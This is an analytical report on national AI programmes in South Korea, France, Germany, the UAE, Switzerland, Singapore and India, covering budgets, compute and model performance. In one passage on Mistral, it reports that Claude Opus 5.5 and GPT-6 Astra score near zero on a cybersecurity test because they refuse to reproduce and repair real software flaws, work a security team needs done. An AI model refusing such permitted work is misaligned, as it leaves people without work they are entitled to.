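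Parliament passed the 2027 budget on 2 December. It kept the future response fund, a new fund for long-term priorities that is to supply the frontier money, but cut the fund's planned spending from 45.4 to 39 trillion won (박, 2026, *'사상 최대' 825조원 내년 예산안 국회 통과…정부안보다 4.1조 순증*). Much of the cut came from moving 11 programmes, such as child allowances and marriage grants, to other accounts (이데일리, 2026, *미래대응기금 사업비 6.4조원 줄어…혼인·출산지원금 등 11개 이관*). The frontier money therefore probably survived. Parliament also tightened its control over the fund by letting the government change only up to 20 per cent of its spending without a vote, rather than the 30 per cent the government had proposed (조, 2026, *내년 예산 '극적 합의'…여야, '미래대응기금 벽' 어떻게 넘었나*).

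By early December South Korea had a budget for the attempt but no developer. 이 (2026) reports in *정부, 4.7조 '프론티어 AI' 12월 공모…내년 2월 출자 대상 뽑는다* that the ministry planned to invite applications as soon as the budget passed and to choose a recipient around February 2027. It expects to name the two winners of the original contest in the same month and to start the frontier programme in March, according to Lee (2026), in *[COVER STORY] Korea's 2-track AI strategy casts uncertainty over sovereign model project*. The contest will continue alongside the frontier programme, with more emphasis on models for particular industries.

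### What 10,000 chips could train

By Nvidia's specifications, a Vera Rubin chip can perform roughly 1.7 × 10¹⁶ operations a second at 8-bit precision. At 35 per cent utilisation, 10,000 of these chips could repeat Grok 4's training run in a little over three months, and could perform about 1.9 × 10²⁷ operations in a full year. If 10 to 23 per cent of that went into final training runs, as at the companies Denain and Wu studied, the developer could use 2 to 4 × 10²⁶ operations to train the models it released.

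This would be between a fifth and a half of the computing power GPT-6 Astra used, and the leaders will have advanced further by the time the cluster has run for a year. But it would be more than ten times the 1.6 × 10²⁵ guessed for Kimi K3, so the cluster could train a model of K3's class even if that guess is too low by a factor of three. Judged on chips alone, Ryu's goal looks realistic, unlike the original one.

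The data budget is about 60 cents per thousand tokens, or $80 for a book of 130,000 tokens. A trillion tokens is a small part of the tens of trillions that a large pre-training run needs, so at that price the ministry is presumably buying specialised material, such as expert writing and worked solutions, and leaving the developer to find most of the text itself.

The ministry has allotted 25 billion won ($19 million) to a programme for frontier AI talent, less than 1 per cent of what it plans to spend on chips. Salaries normally take a much larger share, so private investors would have to cover most of them.

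Those investors are the weakest part of the plan. Sixteen trillion won is about $12 billion, slightly less than Anthropic now spends on development compute in a year. The state can promise its own third, but it can't promise the rest without the pressure on companies that Park warned about. An investor would also want to know who will pay for a Korean model that is about as good as one anybody can download. Ryu answers that a model of that quality would solve a great many problems and that the country needs it as a strategic asset. Kimi K3 running on Korean servers would solve just as many problems, so the case for the programme depends on the strategic claim.

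The ministry has not yet said what would count as success. Ryu said it was asking experts how to define a goal that the public would accept as worth the money. After the trouble with the 95 per cent target, it would be wise to name specific models and tasks and set a date.

### Advantages that few other states have

South Korea profits from the spending that makes frontier AI expensive. Its companies Samsung and SK hynix are the leading makers of the fast memory that AI chips need, and the chip boom has brought in far more tax than the government expected. That extra revenue goes into the future response fund, which will start with 201.5 trillion won ($150 billion), according to *201.5조 '미래대응기금' 닻 올렸지만…2029년 초과세수 끊기면 나랏빚 우려* (임, 2026). The 4.7 trillion won for frontier AI is about 2 per cent of the fund and 0.6 per cent of the 2027 state budget.

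For most countries, a rise in American AI spending only makes competing more expensive. In South Korea it also raises the revenue available to pay for the attempt, at least while the boom lasts. 임 warns that public debt could grow if the extra revenue stops in 2029. A frontier developer would then need new money every year from a government with less to give. (Memory chips may also give the country some bargaining power over its suppliers, whether or not it builds a model.)

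It also has an unusual number of companies able to train large models. When the ministry needed a replacement team in early 2026, it found a startup outside the original five that had the best benchmark score of the group by August. A country with a single national laboratory would have no replacement to turn to. Korea's large firms also help, since SK Telecom can offer a model to millions of existing customers and LG can test one in its factories. Few other middle powers combine engineers, industrial customers and a large budget surplus from chips, so a Korean success would be weak evidence that Portugal or Chile could do the same, while a Korean failure would be stronger evidence that they could not.

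### What the programme has produced

Much of the contest's value lies in *R*, what an attempt leaves behind when it falls short. An industry official quoted by Nam says the contest enlarged the pool of skilled people but risked making eliminated companies look incompetent. Epoch AI lists all four models from the second evaluation as notable. Bae cites Stanford's *AI Index*, which counted eight notable Korean models in 2025, third after the United States and China, though "notable" is a much lower bar than "frontier". Upstage has also worked with FuriosaAI, a Korean designer of AI chips, and their work together could eventually reduce the country's dependence on Nvidia.

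The state is also creating users for these models. Its "AI for all" programme will offer the whole population chatbots and agents built on domestic models, and in August the government chose consortia led by Kakao, SK Telecom and KT to run them. The 2027 budget proposal sets aside 250 billion won ($190 million) for the programme, including rent for about 2,000 B200s, twice as many as each team in the contest has for training. Officials expect this to be enough for 10 million users a day.

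Without that kind of support, demand has been weaker. Bae wrote in his September post that many Korean workplaces still use Chinese open-weight models, and that the project's next goal should be AI that people choose to use rather than a few more points on a benchmark. Those workplaces preferred the Chinese models even though Korean ones were available and the state had spent a year and 200 billion won on an alternative.

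## Well-funded entrants in France, Germany and the United Arab Emirates

South Korea's contest had too little money to show what a well-funded attempt can do, but three other entrants had more, or appeared to. The French company Mistral has raised billions of euros and still trains large models. Its German rival Aleph Alpha announced half a billion dollars in funding in 2023 and stopped competing within a year. The United Arab Emirates has reportedly invested $148 billion in AI since early 2024, but its main recent models are smaller than the one it published in 2023.

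### Mistral's money and chips

Arthur Mensch, a former DeepMind researcher, founded Mistral in 2023 with two researchers from Meta, Guillaume Lample and Timothée Lacroix. The company raised €105 million that June, according to its law firm, Orrick (2026). In September 2026 it raised €3 billion, which Mistral's *Making sovereign, open-weight AI the technology frontier* calls the largest equity round by any European technology company. The round nearly doubled Mistral's valuation to more than €21 billion, according to Euronews' *French start-up Mistral AI raises €3 billion in Samsung-led round* (2026). Across its five rounds, shareholders have put in about €5.8 billion, roughly a twentieth of what Anthropic had raised by June 2026.

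Samsung, whose memory chips help finance Seoul's future response fund, led Mistral's September round. One co-lead was the Scaleup Europe Fund, which Stanciuc (2026), in *Mistral raises €3bn at a €21bn valuation*, describes as the European Commission's. Other public investors included Luxembourg and the French state investment bank Bpifrance. Nvidia and several American venture funds also took part.

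Mistral used to rent its computing power from Microsoft, Google and CoreWeave. In March 2026 it borrowed $830 million from seven banks to equip a data centre at Bruyères-le-Châtel, south of Paris, according to The Next Web (2026). It planned to install 13,800 of Nvidia's GB300 chips, with 44 megawatts of computing capacity, according to CRN's *Mistral AI Raises $830M For Nvidia Data Center With 13,800 GPUs*. At 35 per cent utilisation, all these chips together would take about 16 months to repeat Grok 4's training run.

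Mistral hopes to have 200 megawatts of capacity by the end of 2027, including a $1.2 billion campus in Sweden, according to SiliconANGLE (2026). At the same number of chips per megawatt, that would be about 63,000 chips. They could repeat Grok 4's training run, the largest known run of 2025, in three and a half months, but only if Mistral left none of them for its customers.

Mistral has yet to find most of the money for 200 megawatts of capacity. That would cost $7.6 billion at Epoch AI's estimate of $38 billion per gigawatt, or $10 billion to $12 billion at the $50 billion to $60 billion per gigawatt quoted by Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang. Mistral's shareholders have put in roughly $7 billion since 2023, and the company also has to pay its staff from that.

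### How far Mistral Large 4 is from the frontier

The estimate of 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP for Large 4 is probably too high. The model has 49 billion active parameters, so using that much compute for pre-training would have required 68 trillion tokens of text, more than four times as many as DeepSeek used for V3. Training on half as many tokens, still a large dataset, would have taken 10²⁵ FLOP. Mistral may have spent the remaining chip time on reinforcement learning, or used its chips less efficiently. Either way, Large 4 had roughly a fiftieth to a hundredth of the compute estimated for GPT-6 Astra.

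Independent tests also put Large 4 well behind the leaders. Artificial Analysis gave the preview version 38 points in early October. Downing (2026), in *Mistral's new Large 4 trails some Chinese open models in independent tests*, reports that this made it the best model from outside the United States and China, but left it behind open models from Xiaomi, Z.ai, Moonshot and DeepSeek. (The ranking is hard to reconcile with the 47 points that the Korean ministry reported for Motif 3 in August. Artificial Analysis may have revised its index in between, or left Motif 3 out of the comparison.)

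On 27 October Artificial Analysis (2026) introduced a new version of the index, in which tests with private questions or withheld answers carry 60 per cent of the weight. *Le Chonk on the Scales* (Maier, 2026) reports that the finished Large 4 scored 26 on this version, tenth among 23 models.

| Model | Points on the new index |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 58 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 57 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 50 |
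| Kimi K3.1 Pro (weights not yet released in October) | 46 |
| Mistral Large 4 | 26 |

The switch to the new index widened the gap between the best closed model and the best open-weight model from 3 points to 12. This suggests that public tests, whose questions can leak into training data, had made followers look closer to the frontier than they were.

Mistral does better in programming, its speciality. It reports that Large 4 scored 19.7 per cent on a private test of whether a software project's maintainer would accept a model's changes, just ahead of the Chinese open models it chose for comparison. In a blind comparison of code that Mistral commissioned, graders preferred Large 4's answers to those of GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3 in 64 per cent of cases. They preferred Claude Opus 5.5's answers to Large 4's in 78 per cent, a result Mistral had no reason to exaggerate.

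Some of the gap may close with little further training. Three more weeks of reinforcement learning raised Large 4's score on a test of command-line work from 28 to 41 per cent. Lample has built a science team of about 300 people, according to Franzen, and says larger models will follow. In June, before Large 4 came out, Leicht wrote that Mistral had not reached "anything close to frontier parity", which is still true of its general capability.

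### What Mistral sells

Mistral no longer depends on having the best model. It provides what it calls the "sovereign AI layer", which consists of open-weight models, the data centres to run them and the software to use them, all of which customers can keep under their own control. It has more than 125 large corporate customers, including Airbus and HSBC, which can use a product called Forge to train models with the tools Mistral used for Large 4. They can also download Large 4 and use it commercially for free, but a company needs a paid licence to offer it to others as a service.

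For some customers a weaker model is more useful than a stronger one. In one cybersecurity test, a model must reproduce a real flaw in open-source software and then repair it. Large 4 scores 82 per cent, which Mistral says is the highest of any model, while Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra score near zero because they refuse the task. Maier points out that these scores partly measure refusal policy rather than skill. But a security team that needs the work done cannot use a model that refuses, so for this task Large 4 is worth more to it than either frontier model. Other companies benefit too, since two Chinese open-weight models beat Large 4 on the cybersecurity index that includes this test.

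By February 2026 Mistral's annual recurring revenue had grown more than twentyfold in a year, from $20 million to over $400 million, and its target is $1 billion. Anthropic earned $400 million in a little over two days in the third quarter. Mistral's revenue can support a respectable second-rank developer, but its chances of catching up depend on investors and lenders.

### Aleph Alpha's retreat

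Jonas Andrulis, who had worked on AI at Apple, founded Aleph Alpha in Heidelberg in 2019 with Samuel Weinbach. By 2022 the company was selling access to its own family of language models, Luminous, the largest of which had 70 billion parameters. In November 2023 it announced more than $500 million from investors including Bosch, SAP and the Schwarz Group, which owns the supermarket chain Lidl. German journalists later found that only about €110 million of this was paid for shares. Most of the rest was research funding and promised orders.

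Even the full sum would not have paid for frontier development for long, since Anthropic spent $433 million on compute alone that year. Aleph Alpha's market was also disappearing. Meta and Mistral had begun to publish the weights of models at least as good as Luminous, so customers who wanted a decent model below the frontier could get one for free. In September 2024 Andrulis told Bloomberg that a European language model was no longer enough to build a business on and did not justify the investment.

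Aleph Alpha turned to PhariaAI, software that companies and public authorities use to build and run AI applications on their own servers. It works with other developers' models as well as Aleph Alpha's. The company already had suitable customers, such as the state of Baden-Württemberg, which had worked with it on a writing and research assistant for civil servants. Aleph Alpha also kept a research team and published a 7-billion-parameter model, but it had stopped trying to match the general models of OpenAI or Google.

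Andrulis's reasoning was more about *R*, the value of a failed attempt, than about cost. He could have raised more money, but a model that fell short of the frontier would have had almost no commercial value once similar ones were free. A government might value the same model more because it also cares about control and trained engineers.

Abstaining kept Aleph Alpha in business, but the company lost its independence. Andrulis stepped down as chief executive in 2025. Aleph Alpha then made its agreement with Cohere, which had kept training general-purpose models, and by June 2026 Leicht was referring to "Cohere/Aleph Alpha" as one organisation. German ministries that chose Aleph Alpha because it was German now rely on a company partly owned by the Canadian government. Canada is a much less worrying supplier than most, and one company's history is weak evidence. Still, Aleph Alpha's software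 could run on any developer's model, so customers had little reason to stay if a competitor offered something similar.

### Falcon and K2

The Emirati attempt began close to the frontier. In May 2023 the Technology Innovation Institute, a research body of the Abu Dhabi government, published Falcon-40B, which topped the best-known ranking of open models. In September it released Falcon-180B, which it had trained on 3.5 trillion tokens using up to 4,096 Nvidia chips in Amazon's cloud. The usual formula for training compute gives 6 × 1.8 × 10¹¹ parameters × 3.5 × 10¹² tokens = 3.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP, between a sixth and a fifth of Epoch AI's estimate for GPT-4.

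Later Falcon models are much smaller. The largest Falcon 3 model, from December 2024, has 10 billion parameters, and the largest Falcon-H1, from May 2025, has 34 billion. They run on modest hardware, and some are good for their size, but they do not compete with frontier models.

A second Emirati family, K2, comes from the Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence in Abu Dhabi and is unrelated to Moonshot's Kimi K2. K2 Think, released in September 2025, is a 32-billion-parameter reasoning model built on Qwen, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Alibaba. For K2-V2, released that December, the university trained a 70-billion-parameter model from scratch on about 12 trillion tokens. This took about 5 × 10²⁴ FLOP, only a third more than Falcon-180B two years earlier. The largest known training run grew much faster over the same period, from GPT-4's, which took about six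 times as much compute as Falcon-180B, to Grok 4's, which took about a hundred times as much as K2-V2.

At $2 per chip-hour, the final run for K2-V2 would have cost about $8 million, less than a ten-thousandth of the $148 billion that the United Arab Emirates has reportedly invested in AI. Only a tiny part of that money has gone into trying to build a frontier model, so most of it must have gone into other things, such as data centres, power and shares in companies. For example, MGX, an Abu Dhabi investment company, has bought stakes in OpenAI and xAI.

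### The five-gigawatt campus and its conditions

In May 2025 the American and Emirati governments announced a five-gigawatt data-centre campus in Abu Dhabi. G42, a technology group with close ties to the ruling family, is building it. The first gigawatt, called Stargate UAE, is for OpenAI, and the partners planned to open the first 200 megawatts in 2026. The full campus would hold 1.6 million chips if it had as many per megawatt as Mistral's site near Paris, equivalent to 3.9 million H100s and more than twice what OpenAI was using at the end of 2025.

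The Emirates need American export licences for these chips, and Washington used that to separate G42 from China. American officials feared that G42 would pass technology to Chinese companies it worked with. G42 agreed to remove Huawei equipment, and its investment arm sold its Chinese holdings, including shares in TikTok's owner, ByteDance. Microsoft then invested $1.5 billion in G42 in April 2024 and took a seat on its board, under a security agreement that both governments supported. The publicly known commitments concern equipment and investments. They evidently did not rule out using Chinese open-weight models, since K2 Think, which is built on one, came out more than a year later.

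The chips also come with conditions. Reuters reported in May 2025 that a preliminary agreement would let the Emirates import up to 500,000 of Nvidia's most advanced chips a year, a fifth of them for G42 and the rest for American companies operating there. The Emirates also promised to finance data centres in the United States at least as large as those at home. In November 2025 the American government approved the equivalent of up to 35,000 GB300 chips for G42, provided the company met strict security and reporting rules.

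Those 35,000 chips could repeat Grok 4's training run in just over six months. G42 had permission to buy two and a half times as many chips as Mistral planned for its site near Paris, and the Emirates have far more money, yet Mistral trained a larger model. Part of the reason is probably people, since few places outside the United States and China have a team like Lample's. The rest is Abu Dhabi's choice, since it can earn a return by renting out chips, whereas a second-rank model would have to compete with free ones.

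G42 has begun to take this business abroad. In February 2026 it agreed to set up a supercomputer in India with the Abu Dhabi university and Cerebras, an American chip designer. Joshi (2026), in *Early Lessons in the Pursuit of Sovereign AI*, reports that Emirati capital will fund the machine, its chips will be American and Indian law will govern its data. Its stated speed of 8 exaflops (8 × 10¹⁸ operations a second) would match that of about 8,000 H100s at 16-bit precision, not much less than that of the cluster that trained Large 4.

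### The three entrants compared

| | Mistral | Aleph Alpha | United Arab Emirates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Money | €5.8 billion from shareholders and an $830 million loan | Over $500 million announced in 2023, about €110 million of it for shares | $148 billion reported since early 2024, for AI of all kinds |
| Compute | 13,800 chips planned near Paris; 200 megawatts planned by the end of 2027 | A small data centre | Up to 35,000 chips approved for G42; five-gigawatt campus planned, mostly for American companies |
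| Large general model | Large 4 (October 2026), 1 to 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP | Luminous (2022), 70 billion parameters | K2-V2 (December 2025), about 5 × 10²⁴ FLOP |
| Distance from the frontier | 26 index points against 58; 50 to 100 times less compute than GPT-6 Astra | Gave up competing in 2024 | About 190 times less compute than GPT-6 Astra |

The entrant with the most money has trained the smaller of the two recent models. Money matters, as Aleph Alpha found, but beyond some point the result depends more on having experienced people and giving them the chips. Compute is also an imperfect measure of a model's quality, because a well-made small model can outperform a carelessly made large one.

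### The Sovereign AI Index

The *Sovereign AI Index* (2026) from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a think tank in Washington, counts similar projects outside the United States and China that began or received new investment after December 2022. To qualify, a project must have government support in money or other resources, treat domestic AI as a national interest, and involve a real investment in computing, models or data. Where the budget is public, the government has to contribute at least $2 million to a computing project or $250,000 to a model or dataset. CNAS set these thresholds low so that the index would not leave out poor countries.

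The first edition listed 139 projects in 56 jurisdictions, as Pablo Chavez, one of its compilers, writes in *Open Weights and Sovereign AI*. By August the total had risen to 184 projects in 67 countries, according to CNAS's *Sovereign AI's Second Wave Is Coming Into View* (2026). Forty per cent of those countries had only one project. Spending is much more concentrated. CNAS's *The Rise of Sovereign AI* finds that the ten largest spenders account for about 90 per cent of disclosed investment, and the Emirates and Japan together for nearly two-thirds.

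CNAS warns that its totals add up money at different stages, from announced plans to completed spending. For example, the index gives the Abu Dhabi Sovereign AI Cloud a budget of $3.54 billion and more than 4,000 Nvidia chips, or close to $900,000 per chip, many times what such chips cost. The sum equals 13 billion dirhams, the budget of Abu Dhabi's entire digital strategy for 2025 to 2027, so CNAS has probably counted the whole strategy as one AI project. Correcting this would not change the finding that a few states dominate, but the Emirati share may be too high.

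In April, 69 per cent of the infrastructure and model projects had at least one foreign partner. By the August update, the share fell to 63 per cent because about half of the projects added since January disclosed no foreign partner. Four-fifths of the projects with a foreign partner involve an American company. Nvidia supplies chips for 45 per cent of the computing projects, down from 52 per cent in April.

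The fall is weaker evidence of growing independence than it looks, because the index does not apply its definition of a partner consistently. It defines a partner as any organisation whose technology a project critically depends on, even without a formal agreement. Yet the entry for SK Telecom's A.X K1, the predecessor of the model that won the Korean evaluation in August, lists only Korean partners, although SK Telecom trained it on up to 1,536 Nvidia chips, according to the same entry. The entry for a planned Spanish computing centre also lists no partner from outside the European Union, but the centre has not yet named its chips. CNAS itself finds it hard to imagine any computing project outside China doing without American technology in the near term. The true share of projects that depend on foreign suppliers is therefore well above 63 per cent and may be close to 100 per cent.

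### Independence or a better place in the supply chain

CNAS argues that a national data centre moves a country's dependence on American technology from cloud services to chips rather than ending it. That is correct, but the move has some value because, unlike access to a rented model, chips that a country owns last for years after a supplier stops selling them and can still run a model.

Mistral has bought this kind of protection. It can train and run its models in Europe on its own machines and under European law, though it still depends on Nvidia for each new generation of chips, which are subject to American export rules. CNAS finds that Mistral's models tie with Google's Gemma as the second most common foundation for other countries' national models, after Meta's Llama. If Washington cut off foreign access to American models again, Mistral would probably gain customers.

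The Emirates' spending has put them in a different position. OpenAI and other American companies will have expensive equipment in Abu Dhabi, which gives both sides a reason to stay on good terms. But hosting servers doesn't give a country control over the models on them. When Anthropic withdrew its best models in June 2026, the withdrawal applied regardless of where the servers were. Abu Dhabi's financial stakes in American developers don't give it a right to use their models either.

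Joshi considers full sovereignty unrealistic for most nations and recommends "managed interdependence", in which a country accepts foreign suppliers but avoids relying wholly on one. The Emirates only partly fit this description, because G42 had to give up its main alternative hardware supplier to get American chips. Washington is now offering similar packages more widely. According to CNAS's *American AI Exports Need a Sovereignty Solution* (2026), a programme that opened for applications in April lets American companies form consortia and seek federal support to sell chips, models and software abroad as a bundle.

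The protection such a package gives a buyer depends on who owns and operates the chips. Mistral can decide what to run on the machines near Paris. Abu Dhabi's government cloud keeps its data in the emirate, but it runs on Oracle's service, and Oracle, as an American company, would have to obey any order from Washington to restrict it.

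## National models built below the frontier

A country that gives up on the frontier can own both a model and the machines that run it for far less money. The model will trail the best ones by a year or more, but the state can build it around its own languages and laws. The computing costs from tens of thousands to tens of millions of dollars, depending on the method.

### What a training run would cost Brazil or Mexico

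*The Feasibility of Training Sovereign Language Models in the Global South* (Malagon, Ulloa Ruiz and colleagues, 2025) estimates what either country would pay to train a model on the scale of DeepSeek-V3. It assumes 10 trillion tokens and 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, which by the usual formula means about 50 billion active parameters. The paper calls such a model "strategically sufficient", meaning below the frontier but able to support education, legal reasoning and office work in public bodies. In its scenarios, the state buys H100s or older A100s and trains the model for 90 or 150 days. The chip numbers below follow from the paper's formula.

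| Chips | Training time | Number of chips | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| H100 | 90 days | 350 | $13.9 million |
| H100 | 150 days | 210 | $8.4 million |
| A100 | 90 days | 2,240 | $32.6 million |
| A100 | 150 days | 1,340 | $19.7 million |

Electricity never costs more than $0.4 million, so nearly all the money goes on hardware. Malagon and colleagues set a ceiling of $52 million, based on the first-year investment in a Mexican public internet programme, and every version costs less than that. For states with few chips, they recommend longer training runs, which don't reduce the total chip time but let the state buy a smaller cluster.

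They assume that the H100s run at 55 per cent of their peak in 8-bit arithmetic, which is too optimistic, since DeepSeek's very capable engineers reached about 17 per cent of that peak. At DeepSeek's speed, either country would need about three times as many chips, and the H100 cluster would cost $27 million to $44 million. Brazil's 16 per cent import duty would add to that, since the published totals appear to leave it out. Even so, the cost would stay just within the ceiling.

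Power is more of a problem for the larger cluster. On the 90-day schedule it would draw about 1.3 megawatts, and Malagon and colleagues expect extra permits and new transformers to be needed above 1 megawatt. The 150-day schedule would keep it below that threshold, at about 0.8 megawatts.

The comparison also makes the older chips look worse than they are. The H100's advantage comes mostly from 8-bit arithmetic, which the A100 cannot do. At 16-bit precision an H100 is 3.2 times as fast as an A100 and, at the study's prices, 2.75 times as expensive. An A100 cluster would then cost only about 15 per cent more for the same work.

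The larger gap arises because the totals exclude engineers, data, buildings and all the experiments before the final run. A state could do the experiments on its own cluster, but not quickly. If the final run uses 10 to 23 per cent of the chip time, as at the companies Denain and Wu studied, a 150-day run implies two to four years of work on the same machines. Copying a published recipe would shorten this. A fair estimate for such a programme is tens of millions of dollars rather than $8 million.

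### Apertus, trained from scratch in Switzerland

Switzerland has already trained a model at about twice this scale. The universities ETH Zurich and EPFL released Apertus with the Swiss National Supercomputing Centre (CSCS) in September 2025, in versions with 8 and 70 billion parameters. They trained the larger one on 15 trillion tokens, which gives 6 × 7 × 10¹⁰ × 1.5 × 10¹³ = 6.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Hernández-Cano, Hägele and colleagues (2025), in *Apertus*, get 6.74 × 10²⁴ with a more detailed count. Training Grok 4 took 75 to 80 times as much compute.

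The main Apertus run used about 6 million chip-hours on up to 4,096 of Nvidia's GH200 chips, which are about as fast as H100s. At $2 an hour, the run cost $12 million. EPFL AI Center's *Apertus* puts the public investment in Apertus and related models at more than 10 million chip-hours, or $20 million at the same price. The Swiss figures also confirm the doubt about the Brazilian and Mexican estimates, because at the Swiss team's efficiency a run of 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP would take 2.7 million chip-hours, three and a half times what Malagon and colleagues assume.

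Switzerland had a head start because CSCS already owned Alps, one of the ten most powerful supercomputers in the world, with 10,752 of these chips. Most countries would have to buy or rent a cluster first.

Apertus is unusual in being fully open. The Swiss team released its training data, code and intermediate versions of the model, while developers of open-weight models seldom publish their training data. The team used only openly available text and removed pages whose owners had asked AI companies not to crawl them, including copies in older web archives. The text covers 1,811 languages, and about 40 per cent of it is in languages other than English.

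The team also tried to stop the model from reciting its training data. The algorithm skips some tokens when it adjusts the parameters, so the model is never trained on a complete passage word for word. Hernández-Cano and colleagues planted books in the data and found almost no recitation, even of passages repeated 128 times. The exceptions were famous texts such as Shakespeare's plays and the Bible, because the web holds many slightly different copies of these and the algorithm skips different tokens in each.

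On most tests, Apertus did worse than open-weight models that were already six months to a year old.

| Test (per cent) | Apertus 70B | Llama 3.3 70B | Qwen2.5 72B | Gemma 3 27B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge about Switzerland | 67.2 | 74.3 | 70.0 | 71.0 |
| Cultural knowledge, average of five tests | 61.5 | 69.6 | 66.8 | 67.7 |
| School mathematics | 74.6 | 84.0 | 87.3 | 86.7 |
| Graduate-level science | 30.6 | 59.6 | 46.9 | 45.1 |

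The first row is the most awkward for a national model, since American and Chinese models scored higher on knowledge of Switzerland than Apertus, the Swiss model. In science, Apertus scored little above the 25 per cent expected from guessing.

Apertus did better in Romansh, Switzerland's fourth national language, which has tens of thousands of speakers. Hernández-Cano and colleagues measured translation with BLEU, a score from 0 to 100 for how closely a translation matches a human one. From the standard written form of Romansh into German, Apertus scored 44.7 and Llama 35.6. Writing Romansh is harder, and in Sursilvan, one of the regional varieties, Apertus scored 15.2 and Llama 11.9. The comparison covers only one foreign model, so it doesn't show that Apertus was the best choice for Romansh.

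The team has since improved the model by training it further. In *Apertus 1.5*, Xu, Turki and colleagues (2026) trained the 70-billion-parameter version on another 2 trillion tokens of text, images and audio. That takes about 8 × 10²³ FLOP, an eighth of the compute used in the original run. The 8-billion-parameter version now follows instructions better than all the models they compared it with, including open-weight ones, though they acknowledge that fully open models in general still trail open-weight ones.

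The model's Romansh has also improved, according to persoenlich.com's *Lia Rumantscha* (2026). Lia Rumantscha, which represents Romansh speakers, says its own translation system contributed. Few foreign developers would seek out such a partner for so small a market.

### Who uses Apertus

*One year on, has Swiss AI model Apertus lived up to the hype?* (Ibrahim, 2026) reports that Apertus had more than four million downloads by September 2026. Downloads are a poor measure of use, since automated systems often fetch the same model repeatedly. The project's community lead, Oleg Lavrovsky, knows of at least 70 outside deployments and more than a hundred derived models.

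The clearest use of Apertus is in the canton of Ticino, which is moving the automated translation of its administrative documents to the model. The canton's migration office benefits most because it handles personal papers in many languages. In Basel, the news outlet Bajour runs Apertus on its own machines to search years of cantonal parliament transcripts for politicians who have changed their positions, according to EPFL AI Center's *Apertus 1.5* (2026). The Swiss company Proton added the new version to its assistant, Lumo, in September. Anchisi's *Apertus partners with Proton's Lumo AI assistant* (2026) reports that this gave the researchers their first direct feedback from everyday use, a year after Apertus was released.

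Liip, a Zurich digital agency, tested Apertus in a chatbot that answers residents' questions about the city. The new version gave more useful answers and more often replied that it lacked information, but too many of its statements still went beyond the sources provided. Liip had not used Apertus for any client by September. An engineer at Artificialy, a Ticino company that uses the model, estimates that the first version was about two years behind the best American models at release.

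Imanol Schlag, one of the leaders of the Apertus project, says the model "is not about competing with frontier models from private companies". By that standard, it has succeeded with a small group of users who need confidentiality or openness more than capability. Swiss public services in general are not yet built on it.

### SEA-LION and further training

AI Singapore, a national research programme, trained its first SEA-LION models from scratch in 2023 but now adapts foreign open-weight models to Southeast Asian languages, which is much cheaper.

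The engineers download a model and resume pre-training on new text, usually adjusting the parameters in smaller steps than the original developer did. They add English, mathematics and code to the regional text, because a model trained only on the new material would lose some of its existing abilities. They also include translations in both directions, which help the model connect a word in Thai or Burmese with what it learned from English text. They then post-train the model as usual.

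*SEA-LION-v4.8* (2026) describes its training in unusually full detail. AI Singapore started with two of Nvidia's Nemotron 3 models. It trained the smaller one, with 30 billion parameters, on a further 150 billion tokens and the larger one, with 120 billion parameters, on a further 33.5 billion. Using 32 H200 chips, training took less than five days for the smaller model and less than eight for the larger.

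For post-training, AI Singapore combined training on example answers with distillation from a 550-billion-parameter Nemotron model. In distillation, the smaller model generates an answer, the larger one rates each token, and training moves the smaller model towards tokens the larger one rates more highly. Because the smaller model is trained on its own answers, the training corrects the mistakes it actually makes. This stage took 12 hours on roughly 70 chips for one model and 24 hours on roughly 110 chips for the other.

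Together, the two models needed about 13,000 chip-hours, which would cost $26,000 at $2 an hour. The main Apertus run used about 450 times as many chip-hours. The $26,000 excludes staff, data and failed trials, as well as the expensive part, which Nvidia had already paid for.

AI Singapore tested the results on SEA-HELM, a set of tests that it develops with native speakers. Scores for the larger model rose in all seven languages:

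| Language | Nemotron 3 Super | SEA-LION v4.8, 120B |
|---|---|---|
| Burmese | 5 | 31 |
| Tamil | 22 | 56 |
| Thai | 57 | 69 |
| Vietnamese | 55 | 70 |
| Filipino | 67 | 71 |
| Malay | 69 | 73 |
| Indonesian | 71 | 73 |

The gains were largest where the original model was weakest. Of the seven languages, Indonesian has by far the most speakers in Southeast Asia, but it gained only two points. The smaller model's average rose from 47 to 52, but some of its scores fell, including general knowledge in Vietnamese, which dropped from 63 to 56. The comparison by language includes only Nvidia's models, so it shows what further training adds to a given base, not whether SEA-LION beats the best open-weight models of September 2026.

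Other developers build on SEA-LION. Early versions of Sahabat-AI, an Indonesian family of models from a partnership between government and business, were built on SEA-LION's adaptation of Google's Gemma 2.

### Why SEA-LION keeps changing its base model

*SEA-LION* (2025) introduced models based on Meta's Llama and Google's Gemma 2. The next generation used Gemma 3 and Alibaba's Qwen 3, according to *OpenSeal* (2026), a paper on a separate effort to build a Southeast Asian model. Version 4.8 of SEA-LION uses Nvidia's Nemotron, and AI Singapore has also made a version based on Apertus.

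Leslie Teo of AI Singapore told Ibrahim that the organisation chose Apertus partly because researchers can see exactly what data went into it. It probably made its other changes of base model because better models kept appearing. At these prices, AI Singapore can adapt each new generation for less than one engineer's annual salary, and it keeps its own text collections and tests when it switches. A programme that had spent $20 million on its own base model would find it harder to abandon that model after a year.

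But switching to Nvidia's model also meant adopting its tokenizer, the program that cuts text into tokens, which handles some Asian scripts badly. It cuts Khmer, Lao and Tamil text into about five times as many tokens as the previous SEA-LION tokenizer did. The model processes each token separately, so a Tamil document takes roughly five times as much computing and fills the model's working memory five times as fast. AI Singapore suspects that this also limits how much the model learns from Tamil text. It could change the tokenizer, but it would then have to retrain the parts of the network that depend on it.

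The strategy also depends on developers continuing to release good open-weight models. If they stopped, SEA-LION would be left with an ageing base model, though Singapore would still have people who know how to train it further.

### Sarvam and India's subsidised chips

India has used both methods. In May 2025 the Bengaluru company Sarvam released Sarvam-M, adapted from a small Mistral model. The government had already chosen the company to build a national model and promised it 4,096 H100s for six months through the IndiaAI Mission, the state's AI programme. At $2 per chip per hour, that computing time is worth about $36 million.

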